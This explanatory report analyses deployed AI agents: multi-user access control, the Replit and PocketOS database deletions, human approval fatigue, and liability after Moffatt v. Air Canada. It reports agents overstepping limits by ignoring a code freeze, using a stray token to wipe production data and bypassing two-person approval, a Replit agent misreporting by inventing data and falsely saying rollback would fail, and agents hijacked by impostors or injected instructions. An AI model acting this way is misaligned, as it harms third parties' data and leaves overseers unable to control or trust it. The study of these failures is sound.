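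The argument holds for a model on its own, but an agent also has a gateway, which can check which account sent a message before passing it to the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, though they acknowledge that this is harder across platforms without stable identifiers. Comparing the sender's ID with the owner's in ordinary code would be safer still, because the code would run the check even in a new conversation. Verifying the owner is therefore largely an engineering problem. Prompt injection is harder to prevent, because the real owner may ask the agent to read a document written by a stranger, and an identity check does not cover the document.

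Access checks also don't protect people who never ask the agent for anything. Ash published a post about its first week of email outreach that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, then used the complaint to demand more and more. Ash removed names from its memory, and eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. It stayed only because Wendler told it to. The researcher had a real grievance and deserved a remedy, but Ash could not judge when it had done enough. A better stakeholder model, unlike a login, would have helped here.

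### Ranking the people who may give instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. It defines a "principal" as a party whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build on its models) and users (those who write to the model in a conversation).

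The model should generally trust them in that order. The order isn't strict, since users have some entitlements that operators cannot override, and an operator who asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses trust. The constitution compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer and a user to a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Other people in the conversation, other agents, documents and search results are not principals. The model should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, and it should still consider the wellbeing of people who aren't principals.

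On paper, this supplies much of what Shapira and colleagues found missing. It also works to some extent without proof of identity, because it sets a default. The model should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic, so a false claim gains the sender very little.

Under the constitution, the model can be less wary of unverified requests for extra caution. If someone asks it not to swear, it can comply, because it would do so for any user. This reasoning needs care once the model can act. Shapira's request to delete an email also looked cautious, since it was meant to protect a password, but Wendler lost his agent's email as a result. The operator has to decide in advance which actions an ordinary user may trigger, whatever reason they give.

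An agent that ranks people by role still needs a way to establish who holds each role. In the private channel, Ash had already mistaken the impostor for the owner, so a stricter rule to obey the owner would have made matters worse. The ranking also doesn't settle disputes between two people in the same role. If two colleagues are both users and one asks for the other's messages, the operator must supply the rule. The constitution lets operators restrict what users may do, or expand it up to the operator's own permissions.

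The experiment did not test the constitution. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 rather than Claude. Doug and Mira did run on Claude and carried out file commands for non-owners, but the team had asked both agents to help researchers. Askell and colleagues also concede that roles can be ambiguous when a model works within a larger system, and they expect to provide more guidance.

### Measurements with several users

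Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured some of these problems in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* by testing 26 models in simulated workplaces where people with different levels of authority share one assistant. Training data usually has a single "user" role, so a developer has to put everyone's messages in that role and label each with its sender.

The paper says the assistant should choose, from the actions a policy permits, the action *a* that maximises *w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), where *U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves person *i* and *w*ᵢ is that person's priority. The policy forbids serving a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting senior one, and disclosing information to anyone without authorisation. The disclosure rule matters most for a shared mailbox. Urgency may raise the value of helping someone, but it cannot make a forbidden disclosure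 permissible.

In the access-control test, an assistant guards something sensitive, such as a salary database. Some people are entitled to use it, and others try to get in, sometimes with false claims of authorisation. The privacy score reflects how well the model avoids unauthorised disclosure, and the utility score reflects how well it serves the people who are entitled to an answer. These are Yang and colleagues' results for five of the models, out of 100:

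| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever disclosed information it shouldn't have, but it often failed to give information to people who had a right to it. An operator who looked only at its privacy score would miss these failures. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so a model doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

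Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a test with one question per person would miss most of the leakage. Conflict between users caused errors too. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out users' instructions with 94.2% accuracy when they were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

These conditions were artificial. A language model played the people in the access-control test, and the researchers ran matched single-user comparisons for only four models, so the presence of several users may not explain all the errors. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the assistant always had a description of each person's role and authority, yet models still leaked information. An assistant therefore needs to know who is asking, but that is not enough to prevent leaks, and Yang and colleagues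 argue for authorisation checks outside the model. They also warn that a written policy in the prompt or a filter on requests may not be enough, since both had mixed effects in their tests.

### Identity, permissions and separate agents

The six agents ran in a solo architecture with strangers among their users. That was reasonable in a laboratory full of volunteers, but it would not be if the accountancy firm let clients message its tax adviser's assistant directly.

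The firm would first need to verify who is writing. Code outside the model should match each message to a known account, using a permanent identifier or a login. It should ignore display names and email sender addresses, which people can forge, and repeat the check in every channel and every new conversation. The firm would also need a recovery route, which Doug and Mira lacked, for clients who lose their accounts. This could be a call to a phone number already on file.

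What the agent can access then has to depend on who is asking. When a client asks for a document, the search tool should run with that client's permissions, not the assistant's. The person who asked Ash about lost emails would then have received only his own correspondence, however urgent he made the request sound. If someone asks the assistant to delete or change something, it should seek approval from a person with authority over that item. Seniority alone shouldn't grant access, since a senior partner doesn't need every client's medical receipts. Yang and colleagues advise basing authority on ownership, delegation and consent, because ranking people by seniority can reinforce existing imbalances of power.

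The assistant's memory should be separated in the same way, so that what one client tells it can't be loaded into another client's conversation. Only authorised staff should be able to change the instructions that apply to everyone, and those instructions should not link to a document that an outsider can edit. Separate chat sessions on OpenClaw would not provide this isolation, because its documented trust boundary covers the whole gateway.

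If these controls are too complicated to build and test, the firm can run a separate agent for each group of people who trust one another. Its staff could use one agent with access to client files, while the public used another that can give out the opening hours and take messages. A stranger who took complete control of the public agent would then get other people's messages, but no tax returns. The firm would have to maintain two systems, and staff would have to transfer information between them.

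If the firm connects the two agents to save that work, the public agent could pass a stranger's instructions to the staff agent, just as Ash passed its compromised rules to Jarvis in an ordinary message. The staff agent should treat anything from the public agent as it would treat an email from a stranger.

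## A coding agent with production access: deleted company databases

A coding agent writes, tests and runs software, usually for one developer who gives it all its instructions. Strangers can't message it the way they could message the agents in the Agents of Chaos experiment, but it may have access to a database of strangers' records. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, which hold a business's live data. No attacker took part, and neither developer had asked for a deletion.

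### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. The user describes a program in ordinary language and the agent writes and runs it, a practice known as vibe coding. Lemkin wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

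By 17 July, the eighth day, he was complaining that the agent hid bugs behind invented data and false reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He imposed a "code and action freeze", which barred it from changing anything without his approval. The agent then deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* says the agent had also kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

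At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it during development, so it did not have to find a password. SaaStr had assumed that the two were separate, and in its account it asks "Our fault?" without quite answering. SaaStr also says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's instruction worked only if the model followed it.

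Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin it had caused the deletion because it panicked at seeing empty query results. The agent also told him, falsely, that a rollback would not work, which might have kept him from trying to recover the data if he had believed it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that included database changes. Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data himself, while Fast Company credits Replit.

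Lemkin lost working time and, for a while, his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and a review of the incident, NDTV reported, so Replit took on part of the cost. The executives listed in the database had no say in what the agent could access. Nobody has reported any harm to them, and deleting a contact record does little harm to the person listed. The agent also had enough access to leak or falsify records, which could have harmed them more.

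### PocketOS and the domain token

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), PocketOS was using the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

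The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password when one program sends requests to another. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume.

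Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules were both in force. The rule he quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It does not mention storage volumes, so it may not have covered this case. In what Crane calls a confession, the agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but the request that Railway received is better evidence, because a model generates such explanations after the event. Replit's agent was just as definite that a rollback would fail, but the rollback worked.

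On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected the billing records alone to take weeks to sort out.

Railway then restored the data from its off-site disaster backups, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's chief executive told Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026) that this took 30 minutes once he had reached Crane. By then, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without knowing whether the data could be recovered. Leib dates Crane's announcement of the recovery to 26 April, but the copy in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire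 database gets their data* (2026) is dated 27 April.

Crane says every Railway token has full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment. If he is right, PocketOS could have prevented the loss with a narrower token, but he concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

PocketOS and Railway lost staff time. The rental firms spent a weekend on emergency work, and some of their customers presumably waited at the counter. None of these accounts mentions compensation for either group. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Under AI vendors' terms, business customers often bear such losses.

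### A personal tool with other people's data

Lemkin and Crane each treated the agent as a personal tool. Only the developer's side gave the agent instructions, which met one condition for a solo architecture but not the others. The agents' credentials gave them access to data about executives, rental firms and renters, none of whom had agreed to the risk. The renters were customers of PocketOS's customers, so they were unlikely to know that PocketOS, Railway or Cursor existed.

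Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Crane had written rules and was working in staging, so neither developer was simply reckless. But both misunderstood what the agent could reach, and the platforms had encouraged the mistake. An operator still has to check whose data the agent could change or delete with every password and token it can find, because describing the task as "a staging problem" or "a front end" does not limit what a credential can do.

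Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* and found twelve kinds of failure in the interaction between people and agents. Every kind occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent led the work. The way the operator had set up the agent strongly affected what a person could see, stop or undo. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often supervision succeeds.

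Wang and colleagues argue that developers need an option between letting an agent run until it finishes and approving its every step. A supervised architecture can provide this if the operator does most of the work before the agent first asks for approval.

### Building a supervised architecture

The operator starts by separating read access from write access. An agent investigating a credential mismatch needs to read settings and error logs, but not to change them. It can propose a change, and the operator can grant a separate credential for making it. An agent that can read customer records can also leak them, so test systems should contain invented records where possible.

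Next, the operator separates testing from production. After the Lemkin incident, Replit introduced separate databases. Its *Development and production* explains that the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token worked outside it. An operator should therefore try to reach production with the agent's credentials and confirm that the attempt fails. The operator should also move other tokens out of any file the agent can open, or run the agent under an account that can't open those files.

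The operator then separates reversible actions from irreversible ones, and can often make the irreversible ones reversible. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route, so customers can cancel a deletion within 48 hours of requesting it. This would have saved PocketOS's data, though the rental firms could still have lost access to their bookings until someone noticed. A delay also works for outgoing email, which a program can hold for a few minutes, but not for a payment that has already reached another bank.

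Once these divisions exist, the operator can require approval immediately before each remaining irreversible step. With this rule at PocketOS, the agent could have edited test files and restarted staging without asking, but it would have needed approval to erase a volume, alter live records or release new code to customers. Approving a plan in advance is not enough, because the agent may later add a deletion that wasn't in it.

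The reviewer also needs to see what the action will actually do. The request to Railway identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", with nothing to show that it held live data. Even an alert developer could easily have approved it. A useful approval screen would show that the volume belongs to production, which service depends on it, that its backups will be deleted with it, and that the newest copy elsewhere is three months old. These facts should come from the hosting system, because a summary by the agent would repeat any mistake the agent had made, such as assuming that the volume belonged to staging.

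Railway offers something similar for changes made through its dashboard. Abdelwahab describes "staged changes", which collect a customer's modifications and show the differences before any of them take effect. The agent's request went straight to the API and skipped this review.

For that reason, the gate has to be outside the model and cover every route to the data. Lemkin's instructions in capital letters, Crane's project rules and Summer Yue's instruction to wait could not block a command. Crane proposes that the service receiving a destructive request should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a code sent by text message. A code sent by email would not help if the agent can read the mailbox. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told Cursor's agent to run nothing and it then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a bug in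 enforcing its planning mode, so software outside the model can fail as well.

The agent should also have its own identity, with less authority than the developer, so that it can't use a developer's exemption from approval rules. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. That access let it bypass the two-person approval required for production changes, and an Amazon Web Services offering in mainland China went offline for about thirteen hours.

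Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through a service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits the harm, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or find an old token that lets it bypass the service. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

Finally, as in a solo architecture, the operator keeps backups that the agent cannot reach, here under a separate account whose credentials the agent never receives. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume would also delete the backups on it. A trial restore from a backup stored elsewhere would have exposed the three-month gap before the deletion. Railway's disaster backups saved the company, but Crane could neither inspect them nor start the recovery himself.

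### How well people supervise

A supervised architecture depends on the reviewer paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Clicking "approve" without reading becomes more reasonable as harmless requests become more frequent, and a dangerous request looks much like the others.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with agents, including the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to notes on the study in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in.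 This could be a sensible way to supervise a long job, but nobody could have interrupted PocketOS's nine-second deletion. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users having to change the setting to give the agent more independence.

According to the notes, 0.8% of all actions are irreversible, or about eight in every 1,000. An agent that manages databases may take many more irreversible actions than one that edits text, so the rate for a particular agent may differ greatly from this average.

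Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

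Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which a separate automated check, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default, so the results need independent confirmation. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and a developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. But Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses prompts. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention, but it does leave reviewers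 with little practice at rejecting commands.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Reviewers may also lack time. Software teams usually review proposed code changes, called pull requests, before adding them to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers had not become faster, and the company kept up by having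 them review a smaller share of the changes.

Pull requests written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. They were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41 for other pull requests. People did not necessarily become careless about the code they still read, but they could not examine every change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also connects the growing load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, and it quotes StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

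The decline in human review is less uniform in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate barely changed. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

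### Few gates or many

An approval prompt also records who said yes. If a developer approves a harmful command after fifty harmless ones, the employer and the vendor can both cite that approval. Supervision may then do little except shift the blame to the person with the least time to think. Anthropic's experiment strengthens this objection, because a company that knows reviewers miss about 95% of dangerous commands late in a session can't reasonably treat their approval as a meaningful check. Whoever designed the approval step should share responsibility for the harmful commands that reviewers approve.

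People usually reply that a few well-placed approval gates work better than many. The fall from 17% to 5% supports this, since each additional prompt seems to weaken the next review. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. People apparently engage more with a decision when they can see its purpose. Some of those rejections probably concern the software's design rather than its safety, so the two rates don't directly measure how well people detect danger.

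The evidence that frequent approval prompts work badly is stronger than the evidence that rare ones work well. Even early in a session, the testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands. An operator who only reduces the number of prompts, and still shows reviewers a line of code with an unexplained identifier, should expect most mistakes to get through. Anthropic's experiment also didn't compare ordinary prompts with rare ones that explained the consequences of approval, the comparison an operator would most want to see.

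Permissions and automated checks should handle routine actions, so that people can focus on the few that could seriously harm someone. The agent also needs limits that still hold when the automated check fails. In tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production. How often such a review is worth the reviewer's time depends on the size of the possible loss and the reviewer's chance of catching the error.

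The reviewer must also have enough time and be free to refuse without having to explain a missed deadline. If the only reviewer is the developer who wants the task finished, a second person should approve the deletion of customers' data.

A gate at PocketOS would still have left the company to decide whether to delete the rental firms' bookings. The firms would have had no say, and they couldn't have checked the backups. PocketOS could give them some protection of their own by sending each firm a daily copy of its upcoming reservations. With Friday's copy, counter staff could have handed over most of the cars on Saturday while Crane waited to hear from Railway.

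## A chatbot that serves customers: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The car renters in the PocketOS case never dealt with the agent that deleted their bookings. A customer-service chatbot talks directly to the public, and customers may spend money based on its answers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal had to decide who pays when such an answer is wrong.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement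 fares" in the reply linked to another page on the website, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot and paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight home. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for it retroactively. Moffatt asked for the refund on 17 November and was still asking in February, when an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed out the link to the correct policy and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

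Moffatt took the dispute, without a lawyer, to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

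Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Reliance was the easiest element to dispute, because the chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. This reasoning is persuasive for a customer who asked a direct question and got a direct answer. It would be less persuasive if the chatbot had told Moffatt to read the linked page before booking.

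The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, which it calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the cost of two $380 fares plus taxes and charges. With interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02. The decision's itemised figures give a difference of $670.88, but it contains two $10 addition errors, both of which reduced the award.

A small-claims ruling binds only its parties. Business Law Today points out that this was "not a court decision", and other judges are free to disagree with it. The ruling also left open whether Air Canada's tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on the tariff but did not submit the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. On a mailing list for legal scholars, Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked what the terms were and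 whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. A later case may answer these questions if the airline submits its tariff.

Moffatt was both the user and the affected party, and also bore the loss until the order moved it to Air Canada, the operator. The order came fifteen months after the first booking. Many people would not have pursued a few hundred dollars for that long.

As far as the decision shows, the chatbot could only answer questions. It paid no refund and changed no booking, but it still cost the airline money. An operator who looks only at an agent's tools to estimate the damage it could do will miss this kind of loss, because a company can owe money for what its agent tells people. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the result did not depend on that, so the same reasoning could apply to a language model.

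### Principal, agent and third party

A ticket clerk who gave Moffatt the same answer would have been Air Canada's agent in the legal sense. Agency law involves a principal, an agent who acts for the principal, and a third party who deals with the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative American summary of the law. Under that definition, the principal and the agent must both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

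An agent's promise generally binds the principal if the principal authorised it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, it can also bind a principal who did not authorise it, if the principal's own conduct gave the third party good reason to think the agent had permission. For example, an airline that puts a clerk behind its own desk cannot easily refuse to honour the clerk's promise by citing an internal rule that the passenger never saw.

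A chatbot does not fit the definition of an agent, because it is not a person and cannot consent. This does not help the company, because if there is no agent between it and the customer, the chatbot's statement is the company's own. Rivers treated it in roughly this way.

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent may have information that its principal lacks, have too much discretion, or fail to act loyally. Companies usually respond with incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but he argues that these might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. An airline can discipline a clerk who keeps misquoting the refund policy, but it can't threaten a chatbot with dismissal. Supervisors can read a sample of the chatbot's conversations, but they may miss an error that appears only when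 a customer words the question a certain way. Air Canada's emails suggest that it learned of the problem from Moffatt.

An agent's discretion is particularly difficult to manage in customer service. Kolt discusses an agent whose user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, and asks whether there are implicit limits on what it may do and when it should seek consent. A company that tells its agent to keep customers satisfied creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the agent could satisfy almost anyone with a generous refund.

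### When the operator has to pay

Suppose an airline buys its chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model. After paying a passenger, the airline may try to recover the money from the vendor. Whether it can depends on their contract. The vendor may have given an indemnity, a promise to reimburse certain losses. It may instead have excluded liability for the chatbot's outputs, capped what it will pay, or made the airline solely responsible for checking the answers. If a court enforces an exclusion, the airline bears the loss. If the vendor has to pay, its contract with the model's provider may contain the same exclusions.

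The passenger signed neither contract, so neither limits the passenger's claim against the airline. A company's terms with its own customers can limit those customers' claims, as far as consumer law allows. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by their own AI agents.

It makes sense for the airline, rather than the model's provider, to bear the loss when the error concerns the airline's own fares. The airline writes the refund policy and can test the chatbot against it, while a provider with thousands of business customers cannot check all their rules. The argument is weaker if the airline supplied the correct text but the model produced a different rule, since the airline cannot retrain the model. A contract could treat these two failures differently, but the parties would then need evidence of which one had occurred. Reed Smith's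 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recommends that companies review their indemnities and secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim. For a chatbot, that information would include records of the text the model received and its answer.

Insurance may move the loss again, from the airline to its insurer, unless the policy excludes losses caused by AI. With that exclusion, the airline pays for the chatbot's mistake even though the policy might have covered the same mistake by a clerk. One award of $812.02 would probably fall below the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer contributes, so the exclusion matters more when a chatbot repeats an error. If 2,000 passengers had each lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have come to about $1.3 million. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional-error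 policies for exclusions.

Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system bring a claim directly against a liability insurer. The decree also creates a presumption that the system caused the harm, which the defendant can rebut. The right to sue the insurer should help when the company is insolvent, but it may help little if the policy excludes AI.

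### California's AB 316

California has ruled out the argument Air Canada made to Rivers. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The defendant may not claim that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). This removes the defence for providers, vendors and operators alike. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

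The law removes one defence and creates no new right to compensation. A customer who sues for negligence must still show that the company failed to take ordinary care, which was already the general rule in California, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. An airline could therefore blame its chatbot vendor, and the vendor could blame the airline's instructions.

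Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument. A company can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have predicted the output, even when both claims describe the same event. A court could deal with this by asking whether the company should have foreseen the kind of error, rather than the exact words. An airline can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes misstate a refund rule, even though it can't predict every sentence the chatbot will produce. If courts instead ask whether the exact output was foreseeable, companies could use that argument to avoid liability in the same cases where the barred defence would have applied.

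### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further than California for some kinds of harm, but its new rules would not have covered Moffatt's loss. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

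Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though someone who takes over their claim or represents them can also sue. They do not need a contract with the manufacturer, so a stranger can claim as well as a customer. The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
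- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

The recitals, which explain the articles, are in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Moffatt's overpayment was a pure economic loss, because it involved no injury and no damage to property or data. If the losses described so far had occurred in the EU under the new rules, the directive would have excluded most of them:

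| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Moffatt's overpaid fares | No, they are a purely economic loss |
| Private emails that Ash sent to a researcher | No, disclosure is a privacy infringement |
| Bookings deleted from PocketOS's database | No, the companies used the data professionally |
| Family photographs that a commercial agent deletes for good | Yes, if the agent was defective |

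The directive's recitals exclude data with any professional use from protection, so a freelancer who keeps family and client files in one folder may have no claim for the mixed files. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the protection more broadly, as covering data not used exclusively for professional purposes. If the owner can restore lost data from a backup for free, there may be no material loss to compensate. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

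A wrong answer that injures someone is harder to classify. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the correct dose, and the customer falls ill. The directive covers the injury, and the chatbot is software. But under the recitals, information is not a product, and the pharmacy might argue that the dose was only information. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* includes a chatbot that induced a user to self-harm as an example of a covered case. Treating such answers as covered seems the better reading, because the recitals' examples of information are the contents of media files and e-books, whereas a chatbot generates its answer while it runs. The courts will have to settle the point.

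The injured person may be able to sue several companies. A business that puts its own name on an agent counts as the agent's manufacturer even if another firm built it, and the model's provider may be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can seek the full amount from either. A contract that makes the operator solely responsible may determine which company reimburses the other, but it cannot prevent the injured person from suing the provider. The directive less clearly covers an airline that uses a chatbot only to answer its own passengers. It does not cover services as such, but it does treat a firm that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

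The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an inaccurate answer alone is not enough. Few customers could examine a language model, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and requires them to presume a defect if the company fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

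All this depends on national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. With less than four months left, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland did not list Lithuania as finished in November, but an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) had confirmed that Lithuania had adopted its legislation.

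Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), so at least four states had finished. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there may have to rely on the older law for the time being.

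National laws will also differ in places. German courts will be able to order software suppliers and other third parties to disclose evidence even if they are not being sued. That could help a customer whose conversation is stored only on the model provider's servers. Germany will still let manufacturers escape liability by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland will not.

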